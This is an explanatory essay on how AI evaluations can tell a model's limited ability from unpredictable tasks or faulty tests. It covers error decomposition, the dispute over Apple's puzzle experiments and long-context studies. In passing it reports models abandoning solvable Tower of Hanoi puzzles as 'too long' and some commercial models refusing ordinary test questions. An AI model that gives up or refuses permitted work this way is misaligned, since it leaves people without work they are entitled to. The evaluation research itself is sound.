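# When AI errors rise with complexity: telling limited ability from unpredictable tasks

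## Why a rising error rate has more than one explanation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it inputs and scoring its answers. In many evaluations, the system makes more errors as the inputs get longer, more intricate or have more interacting parts. The most obvious explanation is that the system is approaching the limit of its ability, but errors can also increase because the inputs do less to determine the answer or because the scoring gets worse. Nobody can tell from the error rate alone which of these has happened.

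Tomorrow's weather forecast is usually good, but the forecast for ten days ahead is often poor. The forecaster's computer model may handle the atmosphere badly, so that its mistakes pile up over ten days of simulated weather. Or the model may be fine, but today's measurements are compatible with both rain and sunshine ten days from now. The scoring may also be at fault, if the long-range forecast covers a whole county but is checked against one rain gauge in one village. Each of these problems would make errors increase with the length of the forecast, but the remedies differ. For example, improving the model would not correct errors caused by a badly placed gauge.

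A *capability failure* is an error that a better processor would have avoided given the same input. *Irreducible error* is error that remains even when the input is used as well as possible, so only more information can reduce it. A *defective item* is a test item whose wording, answer key or grader is wrong, so that its score does not track the quality of the answer. *Complexity* is a measured property of the input, such as its length, number of steps or number of interacting parts, that the evaluator chooses before scoring the model. If the evaluator instead called items complex because models got them wrong, errors would rise with complexity by definition.

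On some tasks, the cause of errors is easy to identify. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested language models on reproducing a text while making a set of word replacements, with a program checking every action. The quality of their work fell as the load grew. The experimenters separately counted the cases where a model lost its place in the text, failed to carry out a rule, or changed a word that no rule covered. Because the text and the rules completely determine the correct output, every error is a capability failure, provided the checking program is correct. Errors in forecasting a company's profits or diagnosing a patient are harder to explain, because the input may not contain the answer.

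### The parts of an error

For a numerical answer, the *signed error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so it shows whether the forecast was too high or too low. The *absolute error* is the size of the error without its sign. Squaring the error also removes the sign, and is more useful for diagnosis because the average squared error splits exactly into three parts.

Fix an input x. Let Y be the outcome and Ŷ the model's answer. Both may vary, since the same input can precede different outcomes and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Then

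E[(Y − Ŷ)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Ŷ | x] − E[Y | x])² + Var(Ŷ | x).

To see why, write m for the average outcome given x and a for the model's average answer given x. The error Y − Ŷ equals (Y − m) + (m − a) + (a − Ŷ). Square this and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the first and last brackets each average zero and because the model's wobble from run to run is independent of how the outcome happens to fall. (A model that has already met the outcomes in its training data breaks this last condition. It has information beyond x, and it can score better than the supposed floor.)

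The first term is the variance of the outcome given the input, often called noise. The second is the squared bias, which is the squared difference between the model's average answer and the average outcome. The third is the variance of the model's answers across runs. An ideal answerer would give the average outcome every time, which would reduce the last two terms to zero, so together they measure capability failure. The first term is the irreducible error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) states that this minimum error applies to any predictor, "human or machine".

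The decomposition is old, and *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) credits it to Geman and colleagues. The third term means something different in the textbook version, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) set out in *Model validation in machine learning*. There it is the variance across models that the same procedure would produce from different training sets. When a single finished model is run repeatedly, the accidents of its training stay the same, so they count as bias. Readers of a "variance" figure therefore need to know what varied, such as the training set or the run.

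Many AI tests score answers only as right or wrong. On these tests, the counterpart of the noise term is the *Bayes error*. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task. If the correct answer is "yes" with probability η given the input, the best policy is to say yes whenever η exceeds one half, and this policy errs with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of this error probability over inputs. With more than two options, the error on each input is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), the predictability of a series is one minus its Bayes error.

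Suppose that a certain set of symptoms means influenza in 70% of patients and another infection in the rest. Always answering "influenza" gives an error rate of 30%, and nobody who sees only the symptoms can do better. A model that answers "influenza" on 70% of its runs errs 42% of the time, so its inconsistency adds 12 percentage points to the error rate. A model that answers "influenza" on only 40% of its runs errs 54% of the time. If it always gave its more frequent answer, the other infection, it would err 70% of the time, so in this case inconsistency lowers the error rate.

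This is why right-or-wrong tasks have no agreed three-part formula. Baygin and colleagues say that no universal identity of that kind exists, and *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) lists odd results of the rival proposals, such as negative variances and a non-zero bias for the best possible classifier. The error rate can still be split into two parts, the Bayes error and an excess. Ushio and colleagues point out that when the excess is small, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help. However, the Bayes error is unknown outside simulations. One way to estimate it is to collect many people's labels for each item, but unreliable labels create a noise ceiling, the highest score that any predictor could be expected to reach against them.

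### Two worlds with the same errors

The decomposition is exact, but an evaluator normally observes only the total error. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes late a delivery van will be. Its mean squared error is 1 on simple routes and 4 on complex routes, which have many stops.

In world A, traffic on the complex routes is more erratic, so the variance of the lateness, given everything in the input, rises from 1 to 4. The model predicts the correct average lateness for every route, so it is optimal and the whole rise in error is irreducible.

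In world B the noise variance is still 1, but the input for a complex route includes a list of planned roadworks. The roadworks shift the expected lateness from its usual level by an amount S, which has mean zero and variance 3. The model ignores the list and predicts as if S were always zero. Its signed error is therefore S plus noise, with variance 3 + 1 = 4, and the whole rise is a capability failure.

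Suppose the noise and S are normally distributed. When errors are normal with mean zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it rises from 0.8 to 1.6 in both worlds. The mean signed error is zero in world A because the model is right on average on each route. It is also zero in world B, where the model predicts too little delay on routes with heavy roadworks and too much on routes with light ones, and these errors cancel.

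| | Simple routes, both worlds | Complex routes, world A | Complex routes, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome given the input | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Squared bias, averaged over routes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of signed error on S | no roadworks listed | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error of an optimal solver | 1 | 4 | 1 |

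On complex routes, the errors follow the same normal curve in both worlds, so no histogram or percentile of the errors alone could tell the worlds apart. Running the model again would not help either, because each model gives the same answer every time.

Regressing the signed error on S separates the two worlds. If the roadworks list also exists in world A but has no bearing on lateness there, the slope is 0 in world A and 1 in world B, where S accounts for three quarters of the variance of the errors. A hundred complex routes are ample, since the standard error of the slope in world A would be about 0.12. The errors must keep their signs because, in world B, an S of +2 and an S of −2 produce equally large absolute errors on average, so a straight line fitted to absolute errors would be flat in both worlds. The evaluator also has to think of testing the roadworks. A flat slope rules out only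 that the model neglects that one signal in that one way, and signed tests on real data can fail in other ways.

Evaluators can compare a model with an optimal solver without guessing which signal the model neglected. The comparison uses an *oracle baseline*, which is the score of a reference solver given what it needs to find the best answer, such as the true process, the relevant passage or a known solution. A solver that knows how lateness depends on the listed facts has a squared error of 4 in world A and 1 in world B. The solver must work from the same facts as the model. One with live traffic reports would beat the model in world A too, but only because it had more information.

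Neither test detects errors in the answer key. If the noise stays at 1 and the model is optimal, but a clerk records the arrival times on complex routes with random mistakes of variance 3, the mean squared error is again 4. The slope is 0, and the optimal solver also scores 4 against the clerk's records. These results match world A's, so someone has to check the records, perhaps against the van's satellite log.

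### Irreducible given what?

In World A, the noise is irreducible for a model given only the route and the roadworks list, but adding traffic reports would remove some of it. Whether noise is irreducible always depends on what information the model has. A coin toss, for example, is unpredictable without measurements of the throw but becomes more predictable with them.

A coin toss obeys Newton's laws, but nobody can predict the result better than half the time from a photograph of the coin taken the day before. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes Joseph Keller's analysis of an ideal coin that has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. Launched at upward speed u, the coin is in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If it starts heads up, it lands heads when the number of turns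 is within a quarter of a whole number. At 20 turns per second, a coin launched at 2 metres per second makes about 8.2 turns and lands heads, while one launched at 2.1 metres per second makes about 8.6 turns and lands tails. Accurate measurements of speed and spin would be enough to predict the result. A more vigorous toss would need more precise measurements, because the ranges of speed and spin that produce heads or tails get narrower.

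Knowing one extra fact about a real coin toss slightly lowers the minimum error rate for predicting it. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins landed heads 50.0% of the time, but they landed on the side that started facing up 50.8% of the time. Someone who sees the starting side and bets on it is therefore wrong 49.2% of the time instead of 50%. At the other extreme, Science News has reported on a machine that flips a properly positioned coin so that it always lands the same way.

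Even in weather forecasting, which is well studied, it is hard to tell how much error comes from missing information and how much from a deficient model. Meteorologists have long held that day-by-day forecasts lose their skill after roughly two weeks, because small errors in the starting conditions grow so fast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts by the weather model GraphCast until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days in a subset tuned over a longer window. Because the adjustments relied on the weather that followed, the result shows only that such starting conditions exist, and it is still unknown whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. When Vonich and Hakim started a second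 model, Pangu-Weather, from the same conditions, its error fell by 21% at best, which suggests that much of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that life outcomes that are hard to predict from today's surveys may become easy to predict with data that nobody yet collects, so researchers should speak only tentatively about how predictable they are. Radioactive decay is at least one firm exception, since in standard quantum mechanics no richer model would make it predictable, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator chooses what goes into the input, but that choice then fixes the best achievable score, whether or not anyone knows it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore goes too far for evaluations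 when it treats the line between reducible and irreducible, for everything else, as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

More data of the same kind may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a single observation of another kind removes all the uncertainty, though no amount of ordinary data can. Similarly, one measurement of the coin's spin would help more than a million more photographs of it. An error that persists despite more data is also not necessarily noise. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with neural networks on a problem whose true probabilities were known. Networks with only one or two hidden units stayed more uncertain than those probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 training examples, and wider networks removed the excess. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*,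 describe a school of thought that would call such error irreducible, because no data can remove it while the type of model stays fixed. They warn that the label can lead people to overlook improvements. The error is clearly a capability failure under the definition based on the best possible use of the input.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) distinguishes between missing context that somebody could supply to a language model and missing context that has no fixed value. An arithmetic problem lacks neither kind. A medical diagnosis may lack the result of a test that a doctor can order, while a request for a good poem depends on tastes that no prompt can specify. Majumdar finds that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, and takes this as a sign of context that nobody can supply. The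 plateau is consistent with that explanation, but a weakness common to all current models, or inconsistent grading, would also produce it.

Irreducible errors are harder to identify when a model can search or ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that an ambiguous request no longer causes irreducible error once the model can ask the user what they meant. If the evaluation allows questions and the model does not ask, the resulting error is attributable to the model.

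How much *elicitation* can improve a score depends on which world holds. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, training and computing time to draw out a model's best performance. Sometimes a trivial change is enough. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a higher limit on output length removed all five failures of one type that two DeepSeek models had shown on mathematics questions, and the share of outputs containing an answer rose by two percentage points. In world B, an instruction to read the roadworks list might bring the squared error from 4 down towards 1, which would mean the first score understated what the model could do. In world A, no instruction or amount of computing time will help, and a tool helps only if it fetches new facts, which changes the task. An evaluator who mistakes world A for world B wastes some effort on prompts. The opposite mistake is more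 serious when others rely on the score as evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

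## Puzzles of adjustable size: the dispute over Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

A puzzle with fixed rules and at least one solution has no irreducible error, so if a language model fails more often on larger versions, the cause is either the model or the test. Researchers at Apple published an experiment of this kind in June 2025, and critics soon argued that the test caused the failures.

### The Apple experiment

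Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The experiment used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
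- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other across one empty cell and have to change sides. They can only move forwards, by sliding or by jumping over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
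- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of n blocks into a required order, moving only the top block of a stack.

A program checked each answer move by move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparisons were between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. "The Illusion of Thinking" also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

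The results fell into three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 or 255 moves.

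The reasoning models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed, their reasoning became shorter, even though they mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

Apple's researchers also put a solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models had trouble executing the steps as well as finding them. The evidence is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure leads straight to the solution, than for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was a trial-and-error search that has to back out of dead ends.

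### Was the test at fault?

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's model Claude Opus had written. Lawsen argued that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design.

The clearest error was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Every answer to these puzzles scored zero, even a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible. The team dropped them in a revised version of the paper and pointed out that accuracy had already mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 crossings. The impossible puzzles therefore explain the zero scores at six or more pairs, but not the drop in accuracy at smaller sizes.

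Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt required the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their working. Writing the list once in the working and again in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks.

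A list for 8 disks, however, takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the token limits, and suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. In one replication, a model broke off its list with the note that this was "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had typically made an illegal move long before the end, after about 40 of the 255 moves for 8 disks and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 for 10 disks. If a model had only cut a correct answer short, its list would have contained no illegal moves.

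Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, and said they had wanted to test whether a model could work through the steps itself.

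These two findings are compatible, since a model can reproduce a procedure without being able to carry it out reliably 255 times in a row. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a task where a model reconstructs a logic circuit one term at a time. Accuracy collapsed as the circuit got deeper, unless the model could write and run code. A test of whether a model can produce the solution to a large Tower of Hanoi should therefore allow code. Forbidding code tests only whether the model can carry out the steps unaided.

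Finally, Lawsen noted that the prompt for Blocks World required the shortest solution, while the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large puzzles. A model that followed the instruction was therefore attempting a much harder problem than the one the program scored. The prompt in the revised paper omits this requirement.

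After these corrections, failures remain on River Crossing with three to five pairs and on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 to 11 disks. These puzzles have solutions that fit within the token limit, so these are capability failures.

### Later tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether output length explained the failures, they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in short stages, each starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the pair often looped through legal moves without making progress. Long answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But solving 8 disks in stages still takes 255 correct moves, so the experiment did not reduce the opportunities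 for a mistake.

Gemini reliably solved a River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle is fairly easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which keeps every actor with the right agent and takes 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty unless the boat size stays the same. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, which allows solutions only up to three pairs. The Apple team's models had mostly failed at three pairs with that boat, so their failure did not reflect a general limit of reasoning models.

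*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) supports Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too early. It tested six models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and separated failures in which the model abandoned the task, stating that it was too long or too complex, from those in which it attempted a solution and got it wrong. Abandoned tasks made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek R1, the two main reasoning models in the Apple study, but 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

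A model that abandons a puzzle might not have solved it even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no such statements. Abandonment and similar worries fell by more than half, and accuracy was higher than after training on all correct solutions. Stopping early is still a capability failure, since a better processor would have carried on, but better elicitation can remove some of it. It is less clear why models stop. Those that expressed the worry overestimated their token use by about 24%, but the experimenters asked for the estimate only after the model had finished, so the overestimate may not have caused the stopping.

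The newest models in published tests of these puzzles date from late 2025 and early 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro continued to do well on River Crossing as it got harder, but every model failed the highest levels of Checker Jumping. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results do not show the limits of current models.

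Whether a model's working gets shorter near the point of collapse also depends on the puzzle. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on a different set of logic puzzles, with five attempts per difficulty level. On Mosaic, GPT-5 solved four out of five at the normal level with an average of about 22,000 tokens, and none at the hard level with about 9,000. On Keen, it solved all five at the normal level with about 14,000 tokens, and none at the hard level with about 40,000. A model can fail while writing far more than it did at an easier level, so the shorter working in the Apple study is not a general sign that a model has reached its limit.

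### Small errors over many moves

Long solutions are prone to error even when a model is very accurate on each move. If each move is independently correct with probability p, a solution with M moves is correct with probability p^M. Lawsen gives the same formula for tokens. For the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, M = 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
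|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares a model's probability of success if its accuracy per move stays the same. A model that solves the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time would solve the 11-disk puzzle 13% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time.

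DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles in the Apple study and collapsed at 9 disks. An 18% success rate over 255 moves corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy per move, the success rate for 9 disks would be about 3%, and a model with that rate would score zero in 25 attempts more than four times in ten. The collapse could therefore occur without any change in accuracy per move between 8 and 9 disks.

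Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models fail on long answers because they choose words partly at random and each choice is another chance for error. When they switched this randomness off, R1 collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, so random choice was not the main cause. But a model without randomness can still get one move in 150 wrong, and such mistakes add up over a long solution in the same way.

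The formula p^M is right only if the probability of getting the next move right, when all earlier moves were right, is the same throughout. What happens after the first mistake makes no difference, because the answer has already failed. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves on a 7-disk puzzle, then an illegal one, then invalid moves for 40 more steps. Those later errors clearly depend on the first, but they would matter only if an evaluator counted wrong moves instead of wrong solutions.

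Other reasons to doubt the formula are stronger. Lawsen objects that it doesn't allow for a model noticing its limitations and adapting. The Apple results also fit poorly with a constant error rate. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves on average, regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks and got past move 100 with 10. Single runs vary widely, so this is only suggestive. The circuit experiment by Koplow and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They supplied the correct earlier steps and asked only for the next one, so mistakes could not accumulate. Accuracy on that single step still collapsed with depth, so on that task, at least, p falls as the problem gets longer.

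### A formula for errors in transformers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a long repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that models also give a little weight to the irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up as the task gets longer. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold.

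They describe the error as a vector with q components. Each component is random, with a normal distribution around zero and a standard deviation proportional to the length of the task, c. For each answer they consider the largest error vector that arises while the model writes it, and the answer is correct if the length of that vector stays below the threshold. This gives the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

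where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. When q is a whole number, a is simply the probability that the squares of q independent standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²).

The parameter r is a noise rate. The average squared error reaches the squared threshold when c = 1/√r, so a model with a smaller r can handle longer tasks. The parameter q is the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, or roughly the number of plausible wrong alternatives to the right token.

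For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, the best fit was r = 0.000075 and q = 3, so 1/√r is about 115 moves. The table compares the accuracy this fit predicts with the accuracy predicted if errors were independent, with p chosen so that both formulas agree at 100 moves.

| Moves | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
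| 400 | 3% | 30% |

The formula predicts almost perfect accuracy on short tasks and then a steep fall, whereas independent errors would already cause noticeable losses at 50 moves. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors does not fit their data well.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear transformations, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at 10 and varied only how many moves the model had to write. They also shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and included in the prompt an explicit rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew, and the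 formula fitted the decline well. They attribute the decline to accumulated small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model, with some smaller deviations. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt specified one method.

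A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because many curves with two adjustable parameters can start near 100% and then fall. The data also don't establish how the errors combine. The formula assumes that they reinforce one another, so that their standard deviation grows in proportion to length. If they were uncorrelated, it would grow with the square root of length, and a version of the formula based on that assumption fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the first version because its values of q are easier to interpret, but one of those values is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

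If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, labelling each digit with its position should help the model find the right ones. Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried a label for its place. Its accuracy rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt, and 1/√r went from about 7 digits to about 16. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a large part of the original error was a capability failure that a better prompt could prevent.

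### Does a sudden collapse have a different cause from a gradual decline?

Utsho and colleagues expected a model that carries out an algorithm to get worse gradually, and one that matches patterns to collapse abruptly. They found abrupt collapses and inferred brittle pattern matching. But they also point out that when each step has the same chance of error, success over a long solution falls so fast that it looks like a sharp collapse. By that reasoning, a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips would collapse abruptly too.

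How sudden the fall looks also depends on what the evaluator plots. With 99.9% accuracy per move, success in the Tower of Hanoi drops from 77% to under 2% between 8 and 12 disks, which looks like a cliff when plotted against the number of disks. Plotted against the number of moves, the same results form a smooth exponential curve. A threshold like the one in Raju and Netrapalli's formula makes the curve steeper without any change in how the model works. A model that abandons every puzzle above a certain length would produce a cliff on either graph.

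The model's answers are more informative than the shape of the curve. A list of correct moves that ends early suggests that the model stopped, while an illegal move in the middle suggests an execution error. The model may have chosen the wrong move or lost track of where the pieces are. *LEAD* (2026) separates these two causes by giving the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requiring it to write down the new position after every move.

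## Long documents: handing the model the evidence it needs

A larger Tower of Hanoi takes more moves to solve, so the task grows with the input. With documents, an evaluator can make the input longer without changing the task. The evaluator picks a question that a model answers well from a short text, adds unrelated material to that text, and asks the question again.

If added text z is irrelevant to the correct answer Y for a short input x, then P(Y | x, z) = P(Y | x), so the Bayes error is the same with and without z. An ideal reader would ignore the added text and answer as before. Any loss of accuracy is therefore a capability failure, provided that the text really is irrelevant, the whole input fits within the model's limit, and the scoring works equally well at both lengths.

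### Padding that carries no information

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used this design to find out whether accuracy falls even when a model can still find the relevant passage. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The problems came from four sets:

- In variable summation, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
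- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The evidence included worked steps.
- MMLU consists of exam questions with four options.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs that match a description.

The filler was essays by Paul Graham. The main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with inputs of up to 30,000 tokens, a length both models officially support. In separate runs, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any change in wording as a failure.

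They then repeated the accuracy test with weaker kinds of filler. They replaced the essays with blank space, and in another version put that space before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, blocking the model's attention to it. With masking, the model attends to the same words as in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question differs.

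The table shows the percentage points lost at 30,000 tokens on three of the four sets.

| | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy lost, essays | Exact recitation lost, essays | Accuracy lost, blank space in between | Accuracy lost, blank space before evidence | Accuracy lost, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | 96% | 85 | 17 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 88% | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
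| Llama, MMLU | 63% | 24 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Mistral, variable summation | 68% | 66 | 1 | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 71% | 34 | 11 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | 20 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

On HumanEval, the essays reduced Llama's accuracy from 57% to 10% and Mistral's from 35% to 0%. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the scores without filler varied by a few points between experiments, so the table's small differences mean little.

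Retrieval was not always perfect, despite the paper's title. Mistral's recitation of MMLU questions fell by more than its accuracy, so failure to find the evidence could explain the whole loss in accuracy. The evidence is much stronger where recitation held up. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU questions exactly, with or without the essays, so the questions it could not recite account for at most 3 of the 24 points it lost. Mistral's MMLU result is also clear at 15,000 tokens, where it recited the questions slightly better than without filler but its accuracy was 17 points lower.

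A correct recitation shows that a model can find the evidence when told to, but the model may have overlooked that evidence when solving the problem, which it did in a separate run. In one example, the failure clearly came after retrieval. With 25,000 blank tokens in the input, a model correctly worked out that a variable equalled 100, then wrote a few lines later that it did not have the variable's value.

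Models still perform worse when the filler is masked, so distraction is not the only cause. Du and colleagues connect these losses to earlier findings that training leaves models less able to handle some positions in a long input.

Larger commercial models did better with blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every variable summation right at 30,000 tokens. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points, while Gemini gained 6. Anthropic's Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the lower score suggests refusals or answers in a form that the scoring did not recognise. The reported Claude results for variable summation and HumanEval are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for the commercial models because they sometimes refused.

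The proposed remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from that copy in a fresh prompt without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 36% to 67%. The method also added nearly 6 points without filler, so part of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question answering in RULER, an established long-context benchmark. The method works only if the model copies the right evidence, and failed retrieval made the small open models' results on RULER worse than without the method.

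### Tests on newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. A more recent experiment suggests that stronger models tolerate longer inputs but can have the same problem. Liu and Liu (2026) describe it in *Reading Is Not Using*, an August draft that they call very preliminary. They gave models financial filings from twelve American companies and asked for investment judgements. Each filing contained one invented but plausible risk disclosure, such as the size of a legal settlement. They measured the disclosure's influence by comparing the judgement with the average judgement when neutral text of the same length replaced it. They then added unrelated text to lengthen the filing from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

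In the short filing, the disclosure raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text, but even at 128,000 tokens the model could still state the disclosed facts for all twelve companies when asked. In a more capable commercial model, the disclosure lost about half its effect at full length. In the largest open model Liu and Liu tested, the effect at full length was still 3.4 points, about the same as the main model's in the short filing.

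Real disclosures gave a similar result. In twenty complete annual reports, the model retrieved the disclosure correctly every time, but removing it made essentially no difference to the model's judgement.

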